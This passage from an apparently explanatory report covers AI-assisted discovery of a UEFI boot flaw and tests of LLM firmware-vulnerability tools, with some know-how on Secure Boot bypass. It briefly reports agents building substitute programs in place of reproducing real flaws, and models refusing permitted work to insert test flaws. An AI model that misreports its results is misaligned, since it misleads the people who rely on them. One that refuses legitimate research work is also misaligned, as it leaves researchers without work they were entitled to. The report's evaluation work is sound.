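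Reports differ on how long an attack would last. TechRadar warned that neither reinstalling the operating system nor replacing the hard drive would help, while Infobae reported that the malicious code runs only once and does not persist. Infobae's description fits the flaw itself, because the overflow changes memory and a restart erases the change. But an attacker could use that one run to install something permanent, such as a bootkit. TechRadar's warning could then apply if the malware was in the firmware.

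### The score of 9.5

CVSS scores reflect how difficult an attack is and how much damage it can do. This flaw scores high because the attacker can be elsewhere on the network, needs no account on the machine and may gain complete control before any defence starts. By comparison, the GRUB2 file system overflows, which require local access, scored about 6.4.

Horn's GRUB2 flaw, which also affected network booting, is a closer comparison and scored 7.5. Part of the difference may come from the scoring scale. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) gives the 9.5 as a CVSS 4.0 score. CVSS 4.0 is the newest version and calculates scores differently from earlier ones.

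The score also doesn't reflect how many machines are exposed. A server that starts only from its own disk never opens the vulnerable listener, and an internet connection alone doesn't make a machine vulnerable. The danger is greatest where machines often start over a network that an attacker can reach.

### Google's pipeline

Google's team used a review pipeline built on its Gemini language models. According to The Hacker News, the pipeline cross-checks candidate findings, filters out duplicates and tests whether the findings are reachable before an engineer sees them.

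The process begins with candidates, which are places in the code that a model flags as suspicious. These are still unverified, because the model may have misread the code or missed a check in another function.

Cross-checking should catch such mistakes. Microsoft's researchers could check Security Copilot's five JFFS2 reports by hand, but a system that reviews a whole code base may produce far more. Cross-checking is less reliable when the two models are similar, because both may misunderstand the code in the same way.

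The pipeline then filters out duplicate reports. A single error can lead to several reports, especially if the model examines the same code more than once or describes the problem in different words. CVE-2026-97631 shows why filtering them is difficult. The IPv4 and IPv6 functions contain the same mistake, so two reports about them have one cause but require changes in two places. A filter that discarded the second report could leave one of the functions unfixed.

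The reachability test checks whether an attacker's input can reach the flawed line. For this flaw, that depends on different parts of the code. The driver must accept error messages during network boot, an outsider must be able to send one, and no earlier function may reject it for being too long. If any of these conditions were false, the copying code would still be wrong, but an attacker could not exploit it.

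An engineer reviews a finding only after these stages. In this case, Google's engineers also built the working demonstration. That is stronger evidence than even a convincing explanation from a model, because it shows directly whether the machine starts the unsigned system.

The order of the stages makes sense if engineers' time is the main limit. But every filter can discard a real flaw, and the engineers would not know because they see only what is left. A pipeline may produce very few false positives because its filters discard many difficult but genuine cases.

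### Anthropic's model

Anthropic used an unreleased internal research model, which it presents as Claude, the name of its family of language models. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies what its models can do in areas such as computer security, ran the project. The model worked from the source code alone, without crash dumps (records of memory saved when a program fails) or testing tools to point it towards the error.

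That makes the search quite different from fuzzing, where a crash gives the researcher a place to start. The model had to find the wrong calculation by reading the code, then determine that a network message could trigger it. Security Copilot had also read code for Microsoft's audit, but people chose the file system and sorted its reports.

After finding the flaw, Anthropic's model also produced most of what a maintainer needs to deal with it:

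- It wrote a fix for the driver.
- It wrote unit tests, which are small programs that run one function with chosen inputs and check the result. A useful test here would confirm that the driver never writes beyond its 504 bytes.
- It adapted the fix to older versions of EDK II, a task called backporting. Manufacturers often build firmware from an older version, and a patch for the newest code may not fit.
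- It wrote detection rules, which help security tools recognise an attempted attack.

Anthropic's researchers verified this work before the fix went to the maintainers. Verification was worthwhile because a fix can stop the obvious overflow but leave the IPv6 function unprotected, or reject messages that the driver should accept, and a unit test written by the same model could miss the same case. The Hacker News reports the verification but gives no details of what the researchers corrected, so it is hard to tell how close the model's first version was to being usable.

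It is also unclear how much of the model's code ended up in EDK II. TianoCore merged a fix on October 15, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. The advisory credits Matrosov and Holmes-Mitra with the recommended fix, according to an Albanian news report, *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*. The model may have written the first draft, but the final change was probably a joint effort.

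A model that can write a correct patch with tests could save maintainers much of the kind of repair work that people did after Microsoft's audit. It would be especially useful for NetworkPkg, which has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

### How independent the two discoveries were

Google and Anthropic used different models and methods, and both say they found the flaw independently. If so, this is better evidence than one company's success would be, because a single discovery could be due to luck or a peculiarity of one model. People had overlooked the error for many years, and then two systems found it within about four months, so it seems likely that the models had become good enough to find it around that time.

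Google found the flaw in May, well before any information about it was public. Anthropic found it in early September, the same month that the firmware supplier AMI published a proposed fix ahead of the agreed date. The reported dates are not precise enough to establish which came first, but a model that examined an older copy of the code without internet access could not have seen AMI's proposal in either case.

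The people involved were also very experienced with firmware. Matrosov had researched it at Binarly before Anthropic's discovery, and a specialist firmware team ran Google's search. Such people know which code is worth examining and can quickly judge whether a report is plausible. The result therefore doesn't show that someone without this background could have run the same model on EDK II and recognised the flaw in its output.

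Still, neither system could have remembered the flaw from its training, as models can in tests that use old flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that in a separate Anthropic study of known bugs, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to the end of 2024, without seeing any source code. Nobody had publicly described CVE-2026-97631 when Google's pipeline found it, so its models had to find the error in the code.

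### Sixteen years or eighteen

News reports in October 2026 called the flaw 16 years old, and the companies' accounts in November called it 18. The two figures start from different points in the code's history.

The wrong length calculation dates from April 2008. Code added in November 2010 repeated it in the part of the driver that handles IPv6. The earlier reports used the 2010 date, but the companies traced the calculation back to 2008. Eighteen years is therefore the better figure for the error as a whole, though sixteen is correct for the IPv6 copy.

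The second date fits the history of the standard. Quarkslab notes that version 2.2 of the UEFI specification added network booting over IPv6 in 2010. A developer adding this feature would naturally have modeled it on the existing IPv4 code. Copying saved time but put the same mistake in two places, much as similar file system code left several bootloaders with similar flaws.

The error's age shows how long it went unreported. It is weaker evidence that the error was hard to find, because few people may have looked for it, or they may not have looked carefully. Someone may also have found it earlier and kept quiet.

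### What PixieFail shows about human review

Quarkslab had already examined NetworkPkg and, in January 2024, published nine flaws in it under the name PixieFail. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could stop a machine from starting, read parts of its memory, redirect its network traffic or run code.

Quarkslab's interest in EDK II had developed over several months. In June 2023, its researchers found what they called an "unimpressive bug," according to Security Boulevard's *PixieFail Bugs in UEFI Open Source Implementation Threaten Computers* (2024). The company's earlier work had shown that even a bug giving an attacker very little control could let them run code in firmware. The researchers then looked for flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, and network boot was an obvious place to search.

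Several of the PixieFail flaws come from using a length from a network message without checking it. In one, the firmware copied an identifier from a server's reply without checking that it would fit in memory. In another, it reserved as much memory as the reply specified but always copied 16 bytes, even if it had reserved less. Two others left the firmware in an endless loop because a length in a message kept it from moving on to the next item. In a different kind of flaw, the firmware chose predictable numbers for its network connections, a weakness researchers had known about since 1985.

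Two of the nine were in the PXE driver itself, which also contains CVE-2026-97631. Both were buffer overflows in code that handles replies from servers, whereas the 2026 flaw is in code that handles error messages. Quarkslab's researchers had found closely related mistakes in the same driver but did not report this one.

Quarkslab missed the flaw that the AI systems found, but this does not show that skilled people could not have found it. Quarkslab described its work as a "cursory inspection" of NetworkPkg and did not claim to have read every function, and its report concentrated on IPv6. Quarkslab still found nine flaws, so a thorough audit might well have found more, including this one.

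The years after January 2024 are a little more informative, because PixieFail had drawn attention to the package and given other researchers and manufacturers good reason to check the rest of the driver. None of them reported the error in the message handling until 2026. Perhaps few people tried, since reviewing old network code is slow and nobody was responsible for maintaining the package. In that case, the AI systems' advantage was that they could do tedious work that people had left undone. That is still valuable, but it is different from finding a flaw that a human expert could not.

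PixieFail may also have helped the models. Quarkslab's report, public since early 2024, shows the faulty code and explains each mistake. Models trained since then may have learned from it that EDK II's network code fails to check some lengths properly. The researchers who used them almost certainly knew this. Some of the credit for the 2026 discovery could therefore belong to earlier human work, although it is impossible to say how much.

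Matrosov and Pagani list severity scores from 5.3 to 8.3 for the PixieFail flaws. The later flaw scored higher, at 9.5, but the older scores probably use an earlier version of CVSS, which would make the comparison only approximate.

### What is missing from the accounts

The reported details of both searches are enough to explain what happened, but not to judge how well either system works in general. They don't include the cost, the number of runs, the false positive rate or a list of other packages searched.

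The number of runs matters because a language model can give different answers to the same request. If Anthropic's model found the flaw in nearly every run, a maintainer could expect a similar result from a single review. If it succeeded once in several hundred runs, the discovery would still be valid, but repeating it could be expensive. Both companies use their own models, so they may spend much more on a search than an open-source project could afford at public prices.

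Anthropic published more detail about its separate study of 21 known logic bugs, which are errors that make a program break one of its own rules. Researchers ran each method three times per bug. Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of the bugs when it reviewed only the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow.

These figures show how much a hint can help, but they don't predict a model's success on firmware. The bugs were in software for databases, images and data compression, and a logic bug is different from a memory error. For EDK II, the model reportedly worked from the code alone, which rules out crash dumps and similar clues. That still leaves open whether the researchers gave it all of EDK II or just NetworkPkg, and whether they asked it to look for any flaw or for overflows in particular.

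There were good reasons to choose NetworkPkg. PixieFail had exposed it as weak, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among the packages without a maintainer that needed attention. If people chose it for those reasons, the discovery would be no less useful, but they would already have done an important part of the search.

The number of false positives matters just as much to anyone who wants to use such a system. Google built several stages to remove them, which suggests that the models produced enough to be a nuisance. The number of candidates entering and leaving each stage would show how well the filters worked. A system that gives an engineer one real flaw in three reports is efficient, but if only one report in three hundred is real, the engineer may do better with a fuzzer and a week of careful reading.

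Finally, companies are more likely to write about a critical flaw than about a search that found nothing. Anthropic was also searching elsewhere. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* describes a late-October report by the Frontier Red Team on flaws in Linux, Windows, Android and two web browsers, including 62 numbered flaws in Chrome. An unreleased research model found these too, though possibly not the same one. Help Net Security also mentions a flaw that an Anthropic model found in Caliptra, a security component built into chips. The flaw could have allowed unverified firmware to run.

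So Anthropic has had other successes besides the EDK II flaw, but a list of successes leaves out the flaws that the models missed. NetworkPkg may contain others that both systems overlooked. The only way to measure how often models miss flaws is to test them on code whose flaws the testers already know.

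## Controlled tests: how accurately models find flaws in firmware

In a controlled test, researchers run a tool on firmware they have chosen, check what it reports and compare it with other tools. Precision is the share of the reported flaws that are real. For example, Security Copilot had a precision of 20% when one of the five flaws it reported was real. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the tool reports. Researchers can measure precision by checking the reports, but to measure recall they need to know every flaw in the code. Nobody knows that for a real product, so researchers often report only precision when they test real firmware.

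### A tree of agents for device firmware

In *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested FirmHive on the firmware of routers and similar devices. FirmHive is a system of agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as code search. Such firmware can contain thousands of files, and a single flaw may involve a web page, a script and a compiled program. A single agent tends to lose track because it can hold only a limited amount of text and forgets facts it found early on.

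FirmHive divides the search among many agents. They form a tree, which grows during the task:

1. A root agent receives the firmware image and an instruction, such as to find paths from untrusted input to a dangerous operation.
2. A directory agent lists the contents of its directory, picks out what looks relevant and creates a new agent for each subdirectory or file it has picked.
3. A file agent reads scripts and configuration files itself. If the file is a compiled program, it creates function agents.
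4. A function agent follows untrusted input through one function. If the input passes into another function, it creates an agent for that one.
5. Each agent returns its result to the agent that created it, until all the results reach the root.

Nobody sets the number of agents in advance. Each new agent starts with only its own small task in memory, and a shared store lets file agents connect findings from different branches. For instance, one agent may find an overflow in a library while another finds a program that passes outside data to it. Each agent can take at most 30 steps, and delegation can go at most four levels deep. For the hardest task, the trees of agents had a median of 248 agents and nine levels, so the limit of four probably applies separately to directories and to chains of function calls.

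Zhang and colleagues ran FirmHive with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Karonte dataset, a public collection of device firmware. They compared FirmHive with SaTC and Mango, two static analysis tools that trace untrusted input through programs.

| Kind of alert | FirmHive | Mango | SaTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection and buffer overflows in programs | 1,206 | 1,109 | 644 |
| Other flaws in programs | 192 | 0 | 0 |
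| Flaws outside compiled programs | 404 | 0 | 0 |
| All alerts | 1,802 | 1,109 | 644 |

The paper's summary calls the 1,802 alerts vulnerabilities, but the researchers checked only a random sample of 200. They confirmed 142, which gives the reported precision of 71%, and judged 42 to be false. The published counts don't account for the other 16. At that precision, about 1,280 of the 1,802 alerts would be real vulnerabilities.

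Most of FirmHive's lead over Mango comes from kinds of flaw that Mango does not look for. On command injection and buffer overflows, which both tools look for, FirmHive raised only 9% more alerts than Mango. The researchers also checked 100 findings that FirmHive had dismissed as false, and 26 were real. They do not report recall.

FirmHive did far better than other arrangements of agents using the same model. On the task of finding vulnerabilities, it raised 36.8 alerts per firmware image, compared with 1.1 for a single agent and 2.1 for a team with one central coordinator. However, it used about 17.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per image, while the single agent used about 0.2 million, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work.

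The choice of model made less difference. On ten images, precision ranged from 68.5% with GPT-4o to 73.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are all old now, so 71% is a poor guide to what FirmHive could do with a current one.

The results apply only partly to boot code. Many of the alerts concern web pages and Linux programs, and the researchers assumed an attacker on the device's network who can log in. A PC's UEFI firmware has no such web service and consists mainly of compiled modules, an average of about 420 per image in Binarly's scan. A tree of agents could perhaps start from a list of modules instead of a directory, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

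### How rare flaws produce many false alarms

A precision of 71% may sound mediocre, but it is hard to reach when very little of the code is flawed. Suppose that a firmware image has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a flaw. A tool with 90% recall finds nine of the ten. If it also raises a false alarm on 2% of the 9,990 sound functions, that adds about 200 false reports:

precision = 9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

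An engineer would have to read about 23 reports for each real flaw, even though the tool is right about 98% of the functions.

A reachability check can help. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and none of the real finds, about 10 false reports remain:

precision = 9 / (9 + 10) ≈ 47%

The second condition is hard to meet. If the check also removed three of the nine real finds, precision would fall only to about 38%, but recall would drop from 90% to 60%. The engineer would see a fairly good list and couldn't tell that three flaws were missing. Google's filtering stages for EDK II carry the same risk.

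The share of flawed functions in a test also affects the measured precision. If half of the 10,000 functions had a flaw, the same tool would find 4,500 of them and raise 100 false alarms, for a precision of almost 98%. A test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound functions can therefore make a tool look far more precise than it would be on a whole firmware image.

### STASE: checking suspicions with symbolic execution

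Researchers had built a filter of this kind for UEFI without a language model. *UEFI Vulnerability Signature Generation using Static and Symbolic Analyses* (Shafiuzzaman and Sarker, 2024) presents STASE, which uses static analysis to choose where to apply symbolic execution. This keeps the number of paths manageable.

STASE starts with EDK II code in LLVM bitcode, a form between source code and machine code. Written rules describe nine kinds of flaw, including buffer overflows, integer overflows and three kinds specific to UEFI. When code matches a rule, STASE records where the attacker's input enters, which instruction is suspicious and what condition should hold there. From this record it generates a harness, a small program that directs the symbolic execution to that instruction. Generating harnesses automatically saves much of the work, because they are slow to write by hand.

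One example is a function in EDK II that runs in System Management Mode, a processor mode with its own protected memory that even the operating system cannot access. The function writes its result to a buffer supplied from outside. If the buffer overlaps the protected memory, the function overwrites data that an attacker should not be able to change. If the protected memory runs from s up to e, a buffer of n bytes starting at address b is safe when b + n ≤ s or b ≥ e. Symbolic execution looks for inputs that reach the write and violate this kind of condition.

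If STASE finds a flaw, it produces a signature that describes the conditions needed to reach the flaw, the code involved and the state of the machine afterwards. A maintainer can learn much more from this than from a line number. STASE also catches errors that do not crash the machine, which a fuzzer may miss.

STASE detected five of the nine PixieFail flaws in EDK II's network code and 13 new flaws in EDK II. Shafiuzzaman and Sarker based their rule for integer underflows (subtractions that wrap round below zero) on one of the nine, so the PixieFail result is only partly a test on unseen flaws. STASE also depends on people to write its rules and specify which inputs an attacker controls. In 2024 it had a rule for buffer overflows, and EDK II already contained the error in the PXE driver, but nobody reported the error until 2026. Perhaps the researchers had not included the driver's error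 messages among the inputs they specified.

Later work has gone in two directions. *FuzzUEr* (Machiry and Glosner, 2025) presents a fuzzer for EDK II's interface functions that uses static analysis as well as feedback from earlier runs. Other researchers have had a language model propose possible flaws, so that they don't need to write a rule for each kind, and then checked them in a separate step.

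### A test on code that anchors secure boot

Of these tests, the closest to boot code is on roots of trust. A root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that verifies the first firmware and can prove to others which firmware is running. Manufacturers build some of its code permanently into the chip, so they cannot repair flaws in that code after production. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of agents on three open-source root-of-trust projects: Caliptra, for data-centre chips; OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, for server components.

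Many firmware flaws do not cause a crash. In one case, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had the necessary privilege, which is a security failure even if every memory access is valid. To find this kind of flaw, a model has to check the code against the rules for which callers may run which commands.

Some code looks wrong but is deliberate. An attacker with physical access may disturb a chip's power supply to make the chip skip an instruction or flip a bit. OpenTitan therefore repeats some checks immediately and represents true and false with two unusual numbers instead of 1 and 0. An agent that does not know this may report the second check as redundant, or overlook a place where it is missing.

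In Mjolnir, one agent first surveys the project and answers other agents' questions about it. All agents that search for or review flaws receive a threat model, which describes in at most 90 lines what the project must protect and from whom. One agent then examines each source file, another merges duplicate reports, and a reviewer tries to reject what remains. For the surviving findings, an agent writes tests that run in the project's own test system. A final review rejects any test that changes the product's code or replaces the supposedly flawed part.

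### Precision depends on what counts as a flaw

MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir three times with each of three models on Caliptra's runtime firmware, which has about 12,500 lines and handles requests once the chip has started. Caliptra's maintainers judged the findings without knowing which system or model had produced them.

| System and model | Findings per run | Real flaws among findings judged | Precision | Cost per run |
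|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | 100% | $180.03 |
| Mjolnir, Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 | 83.3% | $31.16 |
| Mjolnir, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | $7.62 |
| Single agent, whole directory, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7 | 11 of 14 | 78.6% | $3.50 |
| Single agent, one file at a time, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33 | 9 of 12 | 75% | $4.60 |

Knowledge of the project seems to improve accuracy. Mjolnir's precision with Gemini 3.8 Flash fell to 76.2% without the threat model and to 80% without the agent that surveys the project. The single agents that worked on one file at a time missed checks in other files.

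The 100% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the maintainers often disagreed. At least two maintainers judged each of 56 findings, and they agreed only 51% of the time. They scored −0.04 on a standard measure of agreement where zero means chance. One maintainer tended to count a finding only if an attacker could exploit it on its own, while another also counted missing protections. The research team settled the 26 disputes itself and judged 20 of the findings to be real. Six of Mjolnir's 24 successes depended on those decisions. When the team left out all the disputed findings, Mjolnir still scored 18 out of 18, but the best single agent's score rose to 81.8%.

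These numbers cover what MacDonald and colleagues call security-relevant bugs, a broad category that includes code lacking a required protection, even if an attacker would need another flaw or physical access to benefit. A manufacturer of secure chips wants to know about such code, but someone looking for flaws that let an attacker bypass secure boot immediately would count fewer of the findings.

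Scans of five other targets produced similar results. Maintainers confirmed 27 of 29 findings, including three of three in an early boot stage of OpenTitan and nine of ten in a target that included the permanent boot code of another Caliptra component. The paper reports 64 confirmed findings in total. The number of separate flaws is probably lower, because 37 of the findings come from repeated runs on the same firmware and the researchers did not remove duplicates between runs.

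### Recall on 34 known bugs

To measure recall, MacDonald and colleagues needed code with known flaws that the models had not read about. They reviewed the 295 changes made to Caliptra after a March 2026 release and found 34 fixes for security bugs already present in that release. All 34 were merged after the training cutoff that Google gives for the two Gemini models tested. Mjolnir and four versions of the single agent each examined the release's code once with each model, including the permanent boot code and the stage that follows it.

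| Kind of bug | Known bugs | Mjolnir, Flash | Best single agent, Flash | Mjolnir, Argon | Best single agent, Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a CVE number | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed without a CVE number | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Extra hardening | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

Mjolnir's recall was 29% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50% with Gemini 4 Argon. It found the bugs important enough to receive a CVE number much more easily, but there were only five of these, and an early prototype of Mjolnir had originally found one of them. Finding many of the bugs that both runs missed required knowledge from outside the code, such as a rule in a cryptographic standard or how the hardware behaves across a restart.

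Filtering explains much of the difference between the two models. With Flash, the agents that read the source files found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the reviewers then rejected eight of those. With Argon, they found 19, and the reviewers rejected only two. A reviewer that rejects too much probably explains both Flash's perfect precision on the runtime firmware and its low recall here.

A single run also misses flaws that another run would find. Across five Flash runs on the runtime firmware, Mjolnir reported 25 distinct issues, of which only three appeared in every run and 16 appeared in just one. This variation makes the comparison with the single agent harder to interpret. One Mjolnir run with Flash costs as much as about 40 runs of the single agent, which together might find more real flaws but would also produce many more false reports to sort through. MacDonald and colleagues did not test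 this, and they acknowledge that small differences in recall may be due to chance.

Still, the result is useful for maintainers who want a short list they can act on. But the better of the two models missed half the bugs in the known-bug test, so code that gets a clean report may still contain flaws.

### Why vendor firmware is harder than open source

STASE and Mjolnir both worked on projects with public source code, but researchers usually get a finished PC's firmware as a binary, which is compiled machine code. Compilation removes the comments, the types and usually most of the names. Types show whether a value is a length, an address or part of a larger record. A decompiler can produce readable C from the binary, but it has to guess much of this information, so a language model has fewer clues about what a function is for.

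A decompiler's guesses can mislead a model. *Hacking IoT Firmwares with LLMs*, Hackfest's summary of a 2026 talk by the researcher Ravshan Rikhsiev, notes that the widely used decompiler Ghidra sometimes gets types wrong. His system calculates buffer sizes separately and tells the model to trust those numbers. It also traces paths from functions that receive input to functions that can corrupt memory, and asks the model only about those paths. Rikhsiev reports fewer false positives but gives no scores, and he still checks by hand whether the flaws are exploitable.

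UEFI adds a difficulty because its modules often call each other indirectly. A module can publish a protocol, a table of function addresses with an identifier, which other modules look up while the machine is starting. In the binary, such a call appears as a jump to an address that the program reads when it runs. To follow an attacker's input from one module to the next, a tool has to work out which module supplied the table. If it gets this wrong, it may miss a real path or report one that doesn't exist.

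Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested agents on other binaries. They hid backdoors in compiled programs and asked the agents to find them without the source code. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the tasks. Because the backdoors were planted, this figure is only a rough indication of how well models find accidental errors.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) is closer to firmware in one respect, because it examines Windows drivers, which also run with high privileges and seldom come with source code. Its agents used a decompiler to find where a driver accepts input and then proposed possible flaws. Most were false positives. The researchers removed these with symbolic execution, much as STASE checks the results of its rules, and identified several real vulnerabilities in Windows 10 and 11 drivers.

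### Running firmware to confirm a flaw

Running the firmware is the surest way to check a reported flaw, but Matrosov and Pagani describe testing it as "highly hardware-dependent". A researcher without the device needs an emulator, a program that imitates the processor and enough of the surrounding hardware for the firmware to start.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could reproduce 30 known flaws in the firmware of internet-connected devices, given only the CVE number of each. An agent had to find the right firmware, unpack it, identify the flawed program, get it running and trigger the flaw. Five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2, each made three attempts per flaw, for 450 runs in all.

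The agent triggered the flaw in the real firmware in only eight (5.3%) of the 150 combinations of flaw and model, five of them with GLM-5.2. In 45.3% of the runs, the agent resorted to a simulation, typically building a substitute program with the same flaw because it could not start the real one. Triggering the flaw in a substitute proves nothing about the device, so He and colleagues gave no credit for it at the last two stages. Mjolnir's final review is meant to reject the same kind of false proof.

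The benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce flaws that are already public, so it doesn't measure recall for new ones. The results may slightly overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers chose flaws with plenty of public information and firmware that anyone could download. But the agents had to prepare everything themselves, and a firmware team that already has a working emulator or test board would let them skip the stage where most runs failed.

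Some projects use language models to help a fuzzer instead of replacing it. *FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing to find where input enters a device's firmware, then has agents analyse where that input goes. *PANGOLIN* uses models to work out which requests a device accepts and in what form, so that the fuzzer can send more useful inputs. Both systems are for devices with an operating system already running. Fuzzing boot code would first require an environment in which the module can run.

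### Tests on general C code

Larger tests exist for ordinary software, much of it written in C. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws, proved them and wrote patches. According to results presented by AIxCC, Team Atlanta found the most real-world flaws, mainly using o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3. In CyberGym, a more recent test, agents try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. MacDonald and colleagues still quote a success rate of about 20% for the best agents on tests of this kind, but the security vendor TrendAI (2026) lists 84.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026, and a higher score for its own system. Such scores depend on how much help the model gets. *Needles and haystacks*, a test by the vendor Semgrep, found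 that models given an entire file did less well than the firm had hoped, even on known flaws. The progress probably carries over to memory errors in boot code that has source code available and can run as an ordinary program, such as a file system parser in GRUB2. It carries over less well to missing permission checks, silent changes to protected memory and vendor binaries, because the systems in DARPA's contest confirmed flaws through crashes and similar error reports.

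### Remembered flaws and chosen test sets

If a model has read about a flaw during training, a test may measure its memory. In an Anthropic experiment, models recalled old bugs without seeing the code. The same problem could affect *Automated IoT Firmware Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), which tested GPT-4o combined with Ghidra on Damn Vulnerable Router Firmware (a practice image with deliberate flaws), known CVEs, and a flawed program the researchers had written themselves. The first two may well appear in GPT-4o's training data. The researchers' own program avoids that problem, but they also chose the flaws their tool had to find.

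FirmHive's developers did not assemble its test set, which is an advantage. Zhang and colleagues defend the collection by noting that earlier tools, including SaTC in 2021, had used it. They accept that it may lack rare processors and the latest devices, and plan to add more firmware. They also require every finding to rest on evidence from a tool, which makes it harder for the model to report a flaw that doesn't exist. A model could still use prior information about a well-known router to decide where to look.

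One remedy is to screen the test set for overlap with training data. *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (2026) introduces a collection of human-verified firmware flaws screened this way. It also warns that models trained to detect flaws in general code may not work on firmware.

MacDonald and colleagues instead used dates to guard against leaked knowledge. All 34 of their known bugs were fixed in April 2026 or later, after the models' stated cutoff in March, and the agents had no internet access and no record of later changes to the code. Because cutoff dates are approximate, the researchers add that Mjolnir and the single agents used the same models, so any leaked knowledge would help both. This is a good defense of the comparison between the systems, but leaked knowledge could still raise the recall figures themselves.

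The choice of targets is harder to defend completely. One of Mjolnir's developers works on Caliptra, and the team used its own definition of a security bug to select 29 of the 34. In the main test, however, three Caliptra maintainers judged the findings blind, and the team decided only the disputed ones. The team has published the system so others can try it on different projects.

Newly inserted flaws would solve both problems, because researchers would know every one and no model could have read about them. MacDonald and colleagues tried to use language models to create a set of these flaws. The models had rarely refused to look for flaws or write tests that demonstrated them, but they often refused to add new ones to the code.

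## Observation of devices in use: whether fixes and revocations arrive

A flaw stays on a machine until a fix reaches it, however quickly a model finds the flaw and a maintainer corrects the source code. Fixes for boot code usually take longer to arrive than fixes for ordinary software, and for some flaws a corrected version is not enough. Evidence of what happens after a correction comes from firmware images, revocation lists and security notices. It covers PCs and servers fairly well and embedded devices poorly.

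### Two kinds of repair

If a flaw is in the firmware, each device maker has to release new firmware for every affected model. The fix often starts with a supplier several steps away from the device's owner. AMI, a firmware supplier, describes its part of the process in CERT/CC's notice on the PixieFail flaws. CERT/CC is a US centre that passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned. AMI sends fixes to its customers under a non-disclosure agreement, the customers build the fixes into their products, and a public advisory follows. In the same notice, Fujitsu reported that its PCs and servers had the flaws through firmware from both AMI and Insyde, so it needed fixes from both suppliers.

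If the flaw is in a signed boot program such as GRUB2, the supplier can send out a corrected version with its normal updates, but the old version keeps its valid signature. A laptop that has only ever run Windows will start an old Linux loader that an attacker has copied to its disk if the laptop's db contains Microsoft's certificate for third-party software. Someone therefore has to revoke the old version on every machine that accepts the certificate, including machines that have never used the program.

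Researchers call this kind of attack "bring your own vulnerable driver", after a similar technique that uses old signed Windows drivers. The attacker needs administrator rights or physical access, but doesn't need to find a flaw in anything the owner has installed.

### Eleven forgotten shims

The clearest recent example is the set of 11 shims that ESET described in July 2026. All were version 0.9 or older and had valid Microsoft signatures. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists the products they came from, which include old releases of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS, Oracle Linux and openSUSE, as well as a disk-wiping tool, PC diagnostic software and a program from Finland's Matriculation Examination Board.

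An attacker could use them in several ways:

- Each shim accepts other programs signed by the same supplier, from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred. Many of these are old versions of GRUB2 with known flaws. One GRUB2 from Oracle Linux 7.1 still contained modules that load unsigned code, which suppliers are supposed to leave out of Secure Boot builds. An attacker who uses it doesn't need a memory error at all.
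- Shims this old do not read SBAT numbers. They will start a GRUB2 that SBAT has already blocked on newer shims.
- Shims before version 0.9 also do not enforce the list of revoked Machine Owner Keys. If a company has revoked one of its own old keys, such a shim may still accept programs signed with it.
- The shims contain a flaw of their own. A signed program records the length of its signature in two places, and the shim used one for the signature check and the other for the revocation check. An attacker could make the revocation check examine the wrong data. This works only against revocations of certain certificates, not of individual files.

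The shim project had fixed that last flaw about ten years earlier and described it publicly in the commit message. The flaw had no CVE number until ESET's report, so anyone who looked for known flaws by number would have missed it.

ESET reported the shims to CERT/CC on February 16, 2026. In March, the parties scheduled the revocation and public notice for May 19, then moved both to June 9. Microsoft added the 11 hashes to dbx that day, 113 days after the report. An earlier case took about as long. CERT/CC notified Microsoft about a flawed firmware-update tool on February 26, 2025, and Microsoft revoked 14 versions of it in June, according to CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025). The tool's maker had intended it only for its own devices, but Microsoft's signature let it run on most others.

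About four months is not especially slow for a change that can stop machines from starting, and the delay before anyone reported the shims was much longer. Schneier (2026), in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot*, passed on the view that Microsoft was at fault because it oversees the signing of shims and had not revoked these once their flaws were known. That criticism is fair but incomplete, since CERT/CC also points to suppliers that made their own versions of shim and did not update them when the main project fixed its flaws.

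Poor records made the problem worse. Since 2017, volunteers have reviewed each new shim in a public repository before Microsoft signs it. ESET found no comparable record of earlier shims, and nobody can reliably say how many of them firmware still accepts. The 11 that ESET found may be most of those still accepted or a small part of them.

### What an expired certificate changes

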